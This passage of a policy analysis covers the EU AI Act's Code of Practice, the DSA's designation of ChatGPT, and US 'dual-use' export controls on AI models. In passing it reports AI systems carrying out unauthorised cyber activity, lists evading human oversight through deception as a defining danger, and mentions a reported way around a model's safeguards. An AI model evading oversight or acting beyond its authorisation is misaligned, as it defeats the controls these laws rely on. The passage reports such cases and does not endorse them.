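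A loose summary seems the more likely explanation, mainly because the first requests came only three weeks later and, as far as anyone has reported, did not follow up on it. A request for a provider to explain why it left discrimination out of its assessment would be much better evidence of a change, as would formal guidance that treated rights risks as a mandatory part of the assessment.

### Reporting serious incidents

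The Code covers fundamental rights more firmly through its rules on incidents. Under Commitment 9 of the European Commission's text, signatories must tell the AI Office when their model's involvement has led, directly or indirectly, to a serious incident, or when they suspect with reasonable likelihood that it has. The deadline for the first report runs from when the company learns that its model was involved.

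| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |
| Infringement of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |

The wording on health, property and the environment requires "serious" harm. The wording on rights has no such qualifier, and nothing in the list requires an incident to affect many people. For example, a recruiter using software built on a top-tier model might break EU equality law by rejecting applicants because of their ethnic origin. The model's provider might have to report the case once it learned that the model was involved, even if it had properly concluded that discrimination is not a systemic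 risk of its model. The provider could reasonably argue that a trivial breach should not count because the whole commitment concerns "serious incidents", but this argument reads "serious" into a line that lacks it.

Reporting is a lighter duty than mitigation. The Code's signatories recognise that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the level of detail may vary with the incident's severity. But the company must investigate the cause, describe the outputs that contributed to the harm, and report what it has done in response. It must also consider the incident in its next assessment of the model's risks. Several reports about biased hiring could supply the evidence that was missing when the company ruled out discrimination as a risk, and the AI Office would have the same reports.

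The Code requires signatories to review police reports, media coverage, social media posts and research rather than just wait for complaints. The AI Office has also opened channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on a provider's model. So far, the publicly known reports concern cyberattacks. OpenAI and Anthropic informed EU officials about separate cases of unauthorised cyber activity by their systems, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026).

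### What holds the Commission back

The AI Office has too few staff to pursue every harm that its mandate might cover. In the summer of 2026 it was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, according to Fortune (2026). The Code's drafters wanted 100 staff in the AI safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. They also worried that officials were so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody was assigned to follow frontier AI development. Staff shortages are a poor safeguard against overreach, however, because a larger budget could end them.

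Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Commission may use delegated acts to change only the "non-essential" parts of a law. The leading case on this limit is C-355/10, which the Court of Justice decided in 2012. The Council had used powers under the EU's border code to adopt rules for sea patrols that allowed border guards to stop and search ships and take the people on board to a country outside the EU. The European Parliament sued, and the Court annulled the rules because they involved political choices and could interfere so heavily with people's fundamental rights that the legislature had to decide on them itself.

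Under the AI Act, the Commission may therefore raise the training compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 floating-point operations, since lawmakers expressly gave it that task. It may not use a delegated act to add discrimination or false content to the definition of systemic risk, because that definition is not among the provisions it can amend. A harder case would be a delegated act that made popularity alone enough to put a model in the top tier. The Commission could call this an update of Annex XIII, but a company could answer that it changed the purpose of the tier, which lawmakers had built around capabilities.

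The Commission must also consult experts on delegated acts and send the documents to the Parliament and the Council when it sends them to national experts, according to Mishcon de Reya. Either institution can then block the act by objecting within three months, but neither can block guidelines. This is odd, because guidelines may matter more, as the case of ESM3 shows.

| Step the Commission can take | Models covered | Harms covered | Who can stop it |
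|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act on the threshold or Annex XIII | Many can enter or leave | No direct change | Parliament or Council, by objecting; the courts |
| Designation of one model | One enters | No direct change | The courts, if the provider sues |
| Guidelines on the Act | Can change who counts as a provider of a general-purpose model | Can broaden or narrow "systemic risk" | The courts, usually only after a decision relies on them |
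| AI Office guidance on the Code | No change | Can add to what signatories examine | The courts, as for guidelines; a company can also leave the Code |

As the last row shows, signatories accept that the safety chapter should be read in line with any guidance from the AI Office, and interpreted according to its purpose so that it stays "future-proof". This gives the Office flexibility in interpreting the chapter, although the Act's disputed definition of systemic risk still takes priority.

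EU law also requires proportionality, so an authority may not impose more than it needs to achieve a legitimate aim. The Code applies this to paperwork as well as safeguards, since the depth of an assessment should match the size of the risk. If the Commission told a company to stop its chatbot from discussing election candidates, the company could argue that labels or links to official information would have been enough. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) uses both proportionality and *effet utile* to interpret the Code's rules on who inside a company is responsible for risk. *Effet utile* is the principle that a rule should be read so that it works, and it usually favours a broader reading.

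Finally, a company can challenge the Commission's decisions in court. Under Article 101 of the Act, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The Court can also annul other binding decisions, such as a designation. A ruling on what "specific to the high-impact capabilities" means would settle more than any guideline could. But the Court would rule only if a company refused to comply, received a decision and sued, and such cases take years. Many companies would probably rather adjust a safety report than sue.

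### Whether vague terms favour companies

Carey thinks the vague term "systemic risk" gives companies at least as much power as it gives officials. Lawmakers left the term open, so someone has to define it before a model is released, and developers have the expertise and access to do so. They run the evaluations, decide which risks to measure and write the reports, so in practice they decide how far their own duties extend.

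Carey expects companies to favour risks they can quantify and model technically. He cites the Code's third draft, which moved risks to fundamental rights to an appendix of optional considerations. He also draws on research into online gambling, where codes of conduct helped the industry develop its own morality. On this view, a broad definition leads the public to believe the law covers democracy and equality, while companies quietly narrow it to the subjects their safety teams already study.

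Carey's article appeared in August 2025, before the Commission could enforce the rules, and some of its argument is now out of date. Independent experts drafted the Code, although companies took part. The AI Office can now ask a signatory why it set a rights risk aside, test the model itself and disagree. The term's vagueness helps a company when it decides which risks to address, but it also helps the Commission when it reviews that decision. A provider that reads the term narrowly is therefore taking a legal risk that did not exist a year earlier.

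Carey's point still applies to harms that the Commission never asks about. If officials concentrate on theft and cyberattacks, a company's decision that its model poses no systemic risk to equality will stand, whether or not it was right. An official and a company's lawyers can agree in a compliance dialogue on what the company need not examine, and neither applicants rejected by a biased tool nor a campaign group worried about elections would have an obvious way to find out.

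## Systemic risk in the Digital Services Act and its extension to chatbots

Whether a chatbot giving voters a false account of a candidate's record is a systemic risk under the AI Act depends on disputed readings of Article 3(65). The Digital Services Act (DSA) is clearer. Its Article 34 lists negative effects on "electoral processes" as a systemic risk, and on 31 August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to the services that must assess these risks.

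The DSA does not define systemic risk. Prighter's *Risk assessment* (2025), a compliance company's copy of Article 34, sets out four categories that every assessment "shall include":

- the dissemination of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, with seven named, among them privacy, non-discrimination, and freedom of expression and information;
- negative effects on civic discourse, electoral processes and public security;
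- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being.

The word "include" makes the list of risks a minimum, and Palumbo interprets it as allowing further risks to be added case by case. Hacker and colleagues cite scholars who already bring climate damage under the list, through public health and fundamental rights. They also note that the recitals give little guidance on the election category because member states disagreed about how far platforms should be responsible for political speech. An effect on an election does not have to reach a minimum size, but the assessment must be proportionate to the risk's severity and probability.

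Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks, and gives only examples of what those might be.

### Users instead of capabilities

The DSA's strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The threshold is based on audience size, regardless of how advanced a service's technology is.

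| | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the duties attach to | A platform or search engine | A general-purpose AI model |
| Trigger | 45 million monthly EU users | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 training operations, or a Commission decision |
| Meaning of systemic risk | No definition; four categories in an open list | A definition with several conditions |
| Elections | Named in the article | Covered only if they meet the definition |
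| Effect on the EU market | Not required | Required |
| Typical spread | Between users | From a model into the products built on it |
| Maximum fine | 6% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Hacker and colleagues think the DSA's trigger will hold up better over time, because a platform does not lose its designation when a rival builds something more advanced. It can lose it if its audience shrinks. The Commission ended the designation of the adult site Stripchat in May 2025, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). A trigger based on audience size seems sensible for harms that grow with the audience, but it would be a poor rule for pathogens.

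The DSA's idea of spread does not fit chatbots well. A false post on a social network travels from user to user, but ChatGPT writes each answer for one person and has no followers or reposts. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that the risks are comparable anyway. A chatbot can produce illegal material on request and fit it to the user's level of understanding. It also gives one confident answer where a search engine gives many links, so people may stop comparing sources. The first risk is easy to recognise under Article 34. The second, a slow change in how people think, would be much harder to assess.

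### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

These duties don't apply to a service that is neither an online platform nor a search engine, however many users it has. Article 3(j) of the DSA, whose wording lawmakers settled before ChatGPT existed, defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format".

OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT in October 2024. A year later it reported 120.4 million monthly EU users of the search function, well above the threshold, but the Commission still had to decide whether a service that writes its own answers counted as a search engine. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) urged the Commission to classify it as one based on what it does for users.

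The AI Act partly answered this question. Under its Recital 119, which Lorente and Gardhouse quote, providers can use AI to run a search engine, for example through a chatbot that searches the web, combines the results with its existing knowledge and produces a single output. Lawmakers thus used a non-binding recital in a 2024 law to explain a term in the 2022 Digital Services Act without amending it.

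The European Commission reached the same result in *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, which describes ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it responds to prompts "including by searching the web". According to Search Engine Journal (2026), ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to receive the designation, and OpenAI had already reported an average of 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT search over the six months to 31 March 2026. The only search engines designated before it were Google Search, with 364 million users, and Microsoft's Bing, with 119 million.

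OpenAI has four months from notification to comply. The Commission gives the deadline as January 2027, and PPC Land gives it as the end of December 2026. OpenAI must then assess and mitigate systemic risks, pay for an independent audit every year, keep a public archive of advertisements and give approved outside researchers access to data. Researchers could use this access to find out whether a company has quietly dropped a risk, which the summaries published under the Code may not reveal. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) mentions that the research group AlgorithmWatch is already using the right to request data to study whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites.

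### Election duties for a chatbot

From January, the DSA will require OpenAI to assess how ChatGPT affects elections, even though the AI Act's definition of systemic risk and the Code's list of four specified risks have not changed. OpenAI will not be able to avoid the issue by showing that older models made more mistakes, because the DSA does not require a risk to be specific to advanced capabilities. Hacker and colleagues conclude that false statements about candidates or voting procedures fall under the DSA's election category whenever a designated service generates them. They found only a narrow way to bring the same errors under the AI Act.

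The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024), written for election periods, give an idea of what mitigation could mean. They recommend that services able to generate content should, as far as technically feasible:

- base election answers on reliable sources such as electoral authorities, and show the sources where possible;
- warn users about errors;
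- test the system on electoral subjects, with outside experts, before release;
- measure the factual accuracy of its answers about elections and act on the results.

The Commission also recommends having election measures in place one to six months before an electoral period and for at least a month afterwards. These are only recommendations, issued more than two years before the Commission designated a chatbot, but an official could still use them as a checklist for OpenAI's first assessment.

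The Code's drafters shortened its list of risks on the grounds that other laws covered the ones they removed. The designation makes that argument stronger for ChatGPT today than it was in March 2025. CDT Europe had noted that the DSA reaches a model developer only if it runs a very large service, which OpenAI now does.

The designation also doesn't cover products that other companies build on the same models. A recruiter who pastes job applications into ChatGPT is using the designated service, but one who buys CV-sorting software built on an OpenAI model is not. If a campaign ran its own persuasion bots on that model, responsibility under the Act would fall mostly on the social networks where the bots post. A rival company has no systemic-risk duties for its chatbot until the Commission designates the chatbot or the company builds it into a service that is already designated.

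Experience with social networks should also temper expectations. DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* reviews the Romanian presidential election of 2024 and the German and Polish elections of 2025, and finds "a sobering picture". The system starts from platforms' self-assessments. Naming elections in the law has given officials a clear basis for questioning platforms, but it has not ensured good answers.

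### From the search function to the model

OpenAI counted 159.1 million people who use ChatGPT's search function. In many conversations, ChatGPT does not search the web and answers from what it learned in training. If the DSA covers only answers that draw on the web, OpenAI would have to examine a false polling date that ChatGPT found on a website but could ignore one that the model made up.

Earlier designations offer some support for dividing a service in this way. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its private messages, as Vermeulen and Lemoine note, and it designated WhatsApp for its public Channels feature. But Snapchat users can tell a private message from a public post, whereas in ChatGPT the same model answers in the same window whether or not it searches, and it can start a search automatically. Lorente and Gardhouse would therefore count all ChatGPT users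 towards the threshold.

They also argue that ChatGPT is a search engine even without web access, because its training compressed much of the internet into the model and users ask it the same kinds of question they ask Google. This seems to stretch the definition too far, since a model that answers from memory does not search any websites, unlike the chatbot in Recital 119. By their reasoning, a model run offline on a laptop would also be a search engine, though a very small one.

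Article 34 offers a less strained way to bring the model under the DSA, because it covers risks from a service "and its related systems, including algorithmic systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a related system, and the Commission, in its announcement, claims investigative powers over "any related system" where applicable. Under the DSA's recitals, in the text published by the Council of the EU, officials can request data about algorithms, including training data where appropriate. The recitals' examples are systems for moderating content, recommending posts and placing advertisements, so OpenAI could dispute a request that covered the training of the whole model. It would find it harder to argue that the model is unrelated to its search function's answers, since the model writes them.

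The timing of assessments could matter even more. A designated service must assess risks every year and before it launches any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026), a law firm's note, points out that this may be especially demanding for AI providers, who update their models often and have little guidance to follow. If a new model counts as a critical change, OpenAI would need two assessments, either of which could delay the release. The one under the Code would centre on its four specified risks, and the one under the DSA would cover elections, discrimination and mental health.

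### Recital 118 and the overlap between the two laws

Lawmakers expected some companies to have duties under both the DSA and the AI Act. Under *Recital 118* of the AI Act, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, an AI model embedded in a designated platform or search engine is subject to the DSA's risk rules. The corresponding AI Act duties "should be presumed to be fulfilled" unless someone identifies significant systemic risks in the model that the DSA does not cover.

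The presumption makes sense only if the two laws' meanings of "systemic risk" overlap, and Palumbo treats it as a sign that they do. An official who wants the AI Act to cover election risks could use this argument, because a company could hardly satisfy the Act by assessing those risks if the Act did not cover them. A company could answer that the recital divides responsibility between the laws, with the DSA covering harms to public debate and the AI Act covering the rest. Both readings fit the text, so Recital 118 connects the two meanings but does not settle how broad the AI Act's meaning is.

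The recital could also open a loophole for catastrophic risks. The DSA's list includes "public security" and "public health", and Lorente and Gardhouse place help with designing biological threats under the first. A provider could claim that its DSA assessment covered pathogens and that the AI Act's duties on them were therefore presumed fulfilled. A broader reading of the DSA would leave less to the AI Office, whose staff have the expertise to test models for such dangers.

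This claim would probably fail for OpenAI. Recitals are not binding, and this one covers only "corresponding" duties. The AI Act's rules on reporting serious incidents and protecting models from theft have no obvious equivalent in the DSA's Articles 34 and 35. OpenAI also sells access to its models outside ChatGPT, where the DSA presumption does not apply. The claim would be more plausible from a company whose model exists only inside its own social network.

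Hacker and colleagues accept the presumption only if companies assess the two kinds of risk together. A model with a modest error rate can mislead many people when a search engine puts its answers above the links, and testing the model alone would not reveal this. They cite X's chatbot Grok as a case where the combination caused the harm.

### Grok and the first fines

Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, reports that people used Grok, which X had built into its social network, to make large numbers of nude images of women and children. The Commission opened its investigation on 26 January 2026. Because X was already a designated platform, the Commission did not need to decide what kind of service a chatbot is.

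The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists the risks at issue as illegal content, gender-based violence, and serious harm to physical and mental well-being. It does not list elections. The Commission is also checking whether X sent it a risk assessment before launching Grok's functions. PPC Land's chronology of DSA enforcement, which runs to 31 August 2026, shows no decision in the case. The investigation began ten months before the AI Act's new ban on AI-made sexual images took effect.

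The Commission had fined three companies under the DSA by the end of August, for a total of €870 million. The grounds differ:

- **X, €120 million, December 2025.** The fine concerned failures in its archive of advertisements and other breaches. The archive is a transparency duty, separate from Articles 34 and 35.
- **Temu, €200 million, May 2026.** The shopping site had failed to assess the systemic risks from illegal products, so this fine rested on Article 34.
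- **AliExpress, €550 million, July 2026.** PPC Land and Search Engine Journal report the amount but not the duty that the company breached.

Only the Temu fine is therefore clearly a systemic-risk case. Because it concerned products that were already illegal, it is weak evidence of how the Commission would treat a chatbot's lawful but misleading answers. The fine came two years after Temu's designation, and at the same pace a first decision on ChatGPT would come in the summer of 2028.

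### Whether the Commission can act against lawful speech

Some critics fear that Articles 34 and 35 will turn the Commission into a "Ministry of Truth". In *The Digital Services Act's red line*, the legal scholar Husovec (2024) considers this fear misplaced, although he agrees that the wording is very vague and that companies must examine lawful disinformation as well as illegal content.

His argument starts from the difference between Article 34, which prescribes a procedure for finding risks, and Article 35, which requires action, though companies need not act on every risk they find or treat all risks alike. The Commission's powers then depend on whether the content is illegal. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires any limit on a right to have a basis in law, and the DSA is designed so that parliaments make the rules on content and regulators only apply them. If the Commission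 ordered platforms to suppress lawful claims, it would be taking over the legislature's job, and in part that of the member states. Showing that the order was proportionate would not fix this, because the wrong institution would still have made the rule.

For illegal content, such as war propaganda where the law forbids it, the Commission may therefore demand specific measures, including removal and numerical targets. For lawful content, it may demand only measures that do not depend on what people say, such as slowing the spread of any post that suddenly goes viral or giving users more control over what they see. If such measures fail, parliaments have to decide what to do next. The same reasoning should apply to the AI Act, which also gives the Commission no general power to make rules on lawful content.

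Husovec concedes that the line is hard to draw, since even a fact-checking label restricts someone's expression to a degree. The Commission's election guidelines already come close to that line. They recommend that platforms consider making deceptive election content less prominent if fact-checkers have found it false, and much of that content is lawful. This is only a recommendation, but under Recital 104 of the DSA, officials can count an unexplained refusal to take part in a code of conduct against a platform when they decide whether it has broken the law. A company may therefore see little difference between such a recommendation and an order.

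The limit also binds only the Commission. Companies can still ban lawful content in their own terms of service, and a cautious company may do so to satisfy officials. The DSA gives users some protection because Article 34 lists freedom of expression and information among the rights it covers. A provider therefore has to assess the risk created by a chatbot that refuses every question about candidates.

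Husovec's distinction is hard to apply to chatbots. A social network can slow the spread of all viral posts regardless of what they say, but ChatGPT writes the answers itself, so most ways its provider could change them concern content. Links to sources and warnings about errors come closest to being neutral. The recommendation hardest to reconcile with his view is that providers should prevent the creation of false content with "a strong potential to influence user behaviour". It is defensible for polling dates, but applying it to a candidate's record requires someone to decide which account is accurate, and if Husovec is right, the Commission cannot make that decision.

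## Dual-use: from export controls to AI models

"Dual-use" is another broad term that came to AI policy from an older field, export control, where it describes goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. In Regulation 2021/821, the European Union (2021) also applies it to anything that could help someone make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, which, read literally, includes steel pipes and brewery fermenters.

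Annex I of the regulation makes the term "dual-use" manageable by listing the items that need a licence. The European Commission regularly updates the list to match decisions by four international groups of exporting countries, according to its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). In 2024, EU governments authorised €77.6 billion of dual-use trade, about 3% of the EU's goods exports, and refused €0.2 billion.

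### How a catch-all works

Export control lists have gaps because a product may fall just short of a performance threshold or be newer than the list. A catch-all clause lets officials control an unlisted item because of its end use, meaning what the buyer intends to do with it. Before 2021 the EU had three such clauses, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. They covered items for weapons of mass destruction, items for military use in countries under an arms embargo, and parts for illegally exported military equipment.

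Suppose a German company makes an unlisted pump and a trading firm abroad orders twenty. Article 4 of the regulation works like this:

1. The company checks the list. The pump is not on it, so the company can normally ship without a licence.
2. Officials may have intelligence that the trading firm buys for a chemical weapons programme. If they inform the company that the pumps may be intended for that use, it needs a licence for this sale.
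3. If the company itself knows of the intended use, it must tell the officials, who decide whether to require a licence.
4. The officials grant or refuse the licence. The pump stays off the list, and the company can keep selling it to other customers.

Governments may go further and require a licence when the exporter only has grounds for suspicion. The European Commission's *Information on measures adopted by Member States* (2026) collects these national rules so exporters can find them.

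A catch-all export control lets officials restrict almost any product, but only if they can tie it to one of the named uses. Recital 110 of the AI Act does the reverse, specifying the technology but leaving the list of harms open.

### Surveillance tools and human rights

Article 5 of the 2021 regulation added a fourth catch-all, for unlisted cyber-surveillance items. These are dual-use items "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" by monitoring or collecting data from information and telecommunication systems. The steps are the same as for the pump, but the relevant uses are internal repression and serious violations of human rights or international humanitarian law. An exporter who learns of such a use through its own checks must notify the authorities, as Cassidy Levy Kent's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Cyber-Surveillance Exporters* explains.

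The clause gave "dual-use" a meaning that has little to do with war. Equipment that a government uses to tap journalists' phones now falls under a regime that countries built to stop the spread of weapons. The Belgian research group GRIP argues in *Cybersurveillance and human rights-based catch-all controls* (2022) that this changed the basic approach to export control, and that poorly defined notions of human rights could leave exporters unsure of their duties. *Export control of cybersurveillance items in the new dual-use regulation* also treats the clause as a departure from traditional export control, mainly because it makes human rights an important factor in controlling a flexible range of technologies.

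Legislators made this change openly by adding new text, which is different from an official stretching the meaning of an old word. They also limited it to tools specially designed for covert surveillance, and a recital excludes items for purely commercial uses, according to Akin's *Guidelines on the Export of Cyber-surveillance Items Under Article 5*. The change was also less abrupt than it looks. National authorities had already considered the risk of misuse when they licensed listed items with surveillance applications, according to the Commission's 2024 guidelines on the clause, in the text published by the Council of the EU.

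It is hard to find out how often governments have used Article 5. In 2024 they received 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items, 233 of them for telecommunications interception systems. They issued 293 authorisations and refused 13, compared with 330 issued and 20 refused in 2023. But these totals include listed items, which need a licence anyway, so they do not show how often governments used Article 5. According to Inside Telecom's *EU Failing to Curb Surveillance Exports to Rights-Abusing Regimes, Report Warns*, Human Rights Watch has complained that governments disclose too little and that the Commission's reporting rules separate the type of technology from the destination. The published totals are therefore poor evidence that the clause reaches too far or that officials ignore it.

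### The "dual-use foundation model"

President Biden applied the term to AI models in October 2023. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that developers had trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters and uses across a wide range of contexts. The model also had to perform very well at tasks posing "a serious risk to security, national economic security, national public health or safety", or be easy to modify so that it would. The order gave three examples:

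- making it much easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

Safeguards did not take a model out of the definition. The Commission later took the same position on guardrails under the AI Act.

Several terms in the definition were open-ended. It did not say how to measure "serious", and it introduced its examples with "such as", so the list could grow. "National economic security" could plausibly cover mass unemployment or a market crash caused by trading software. The definition also covered models that did not yet have the dangerous ability but could easily be modified to have it. Despite the name "dual-use", it did not require any military use.

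Still, an official would have struggled to use the definition to cover discrimination or false claims about candidates, because its three examples are all close to a catastrophic-risk mandate. The order's opening also named "fraud, discrimination, bias, and disinformation" as societal harms, separately from risks to national security, but the drafters didn't use those words in the definition.

The reporting duties depended less on the definition than on a compute threshold. Until the Commerce Department set technical conditions, they applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. The largest version of ESM3 exceeded it, so the American rule would have covered a protein model that the Commission's guidelines seem to leave out.

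Companies had to tell the government about their training plans and how they protected them, who held the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do harm. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them as well. These rules gave the department information but no power to block a release.

### After the repeal

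President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The term "dual-use" remained in export control for a while. A week before the rescission, the AI Diffusion Rule had taken effect. This rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, controlled the weights of "advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". The term had a precise limit there, because the entry covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as Faegre Drinker (2025) explains. The Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

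No single term has replaced the old one. The Commerce Department's testing centre, which has changed its name twice, checks models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. By May 2026 Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give it early access to their models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

President Trump then created a new category, the "covered frontier model", in *Executive Order 14409* (2026), signed on 2 June. It concerns only advanced cyber capabilities, a much narrower subject than that of the 2023 definition. The director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold using a classified test. Developers can voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners, and the order's section on these models may not be read as authority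 for mandatory licensing.

The administration finished its voluntary framework for testing AI models in August but has not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October it was still unclear which models the framework covers (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). The government also has an accord with six companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December and to adopt controls that keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Some states have written their own definitions of catastrophe.

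### A catch-all for two AI models

Ten days after signing an order that disclaimed licensing, the administration imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is-informed letter", the American counterpart of step 2 in the pump example. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The company could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it shut the models off for everyone.

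Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). American export rules already cover military intelligence use, but only for particular countries. A requirement covering every foreign person regardless of country or use has no precedent, according to the law firm Mayer Brown in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026).

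The department stretched "technology" and "export" more than "dual-use". For the first time, it treated an AI model itself, as opposed to the model's weights or source code, as controlled "technology". It also treated remote access as an "export", even though it had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not one, and Congress was considering a bill to give it the power to control remote access. Mayer Brown allows for a narrower reading, in which officials were concerned only with what these two models could produce for an attacker.

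Anthropic and the US government disagreed about the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a way around its safeguards, which exposed minor flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt new releases across the industry, though it accepted that government should be able to block unsafe models under a clear statutory process. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns. Mayer Brown thought the public record of the models' offensive abilities gave the stated risk some factual basis.

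Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5 on 26 June, and that the department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. One of Anthropic's customers has sued, arguing among other things that the department exceeded its powers.

OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request on 26 June. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concludes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the framework is now voluntary in name only. It accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but the government was already in a dispute with the company, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Center says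 it is easy to imagine officials secretly demanding changes to a model's answers as a condition of release. It cites no case of this, but if it happened, the government would be using a power justified by cyberattacks to control speech.

### Whether "dual-use" sets any limit

Almost any capable AI model is dual-use. According to Anthropic, the technique that alarmed officials in June amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. Defenders do this every day, and an attacker can use the flaws the model finds. If "dual-use" covers every model that could help both, a company can't tell from the label what its duties are.

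Supporters of the term can reply that it was never supposed to set the limit. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export officials have for decades published figures such as the length of encryption keys or the performance of computer hardware. Companies could work out whether they needed a licence while the government kept its methods secret. American measures on AI differ greatly in how well they meet this standard:

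| Measure | What determines its reach | Published limit? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order | More than 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for biological models | Yes | Reports to the government |
| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Closed-weight models above 10^26 operations | Yes | Licence to export weights; not enforced |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Cyber capabilities above a classified threshold | No | Voluntary early access |
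| Letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | Two named models and all foreign persons | No general limit | Licence for access |
| Chip rule, November 2026 | More than 12,000,000 units of processing performance for companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries | Yes | Licence to supply a data centre |

The reply works for the 2023 order, whose loose definition mattered little because a numerical threshold determined who had to report, but not for the June letter. Anthropic had no threshold to check beforehand, and other developers could not tell from the letter whether their next model would be treated the same way. De Mooy would keep the government's tests classified but publish the capabilities that trigger a review. Mayer Brown suggests a public entry in an existing holding category of the export list, once officials know which technical features worry them.

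The chip rule shows that an exact, published threshold doesn't fully settle when a rule applies. The rule covers a supplier that has "knowledge" that its chips will give restricted companies that much computing power. To show it lacked this knowledge, a supplier must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, and must treat a data centre's failure to supply the information as a warning sign to resolve, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The bureau also appears to claim power over the service of providing computing capacity, which it had previously advised was outside its rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This widened the activity the rule covers without a new statute.

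People who worry about loopholes still have a good reason to want a catch-all, because lists are slow to change. The EU's 2024 update, in force from November, implemented decisions the international groups made in 2023, and the Commission has proposed adding items on which those groups could not decide in time. A letter can take effect the same day. If a model really did help amateurs make a pathogen, waiting a year for a list entry would be indefensible. An emergency power that was limited in time, tied to a named danger and promptly reviewed by a court would address much of the complaint about June while keeping the speed.

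Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose laws that cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. Officials would then not have to decide whether a given model is dual-use. But such laws would miss a small company with a dangerous biology model, a case the 2023 order's lower biological threshold was designed to catch.

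## Societal harm and the scope of AI safety bodies

The 2023 US executive order excluded societal harms such as discrimination and disinformation from its definition of a dual-use model. Researchers who summarise AI risks for governments, and the government institutes that test AI models, have also had to decide whether to cover such harms alongside bioweapons and loss of control. Their decisions vary widely, and ministers have sometimes changed an institute's scope in a single announcement.

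### Thirteen kinds of systemic risk

While the Code's drafters were at work, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) examined what academics count as a systemic risk from AI in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. They searched three databases for work that paired AI with phrases such as "catastrophic risk", "existential harm", "systemic risk" and "societal impact", and found 1,781 documents. After removing duplicates, three researchers independently screened the remaining 1,452 by title and abstract, checked 112 of them more thoroughly and kept 86. From these they identified 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources that contribute to them.

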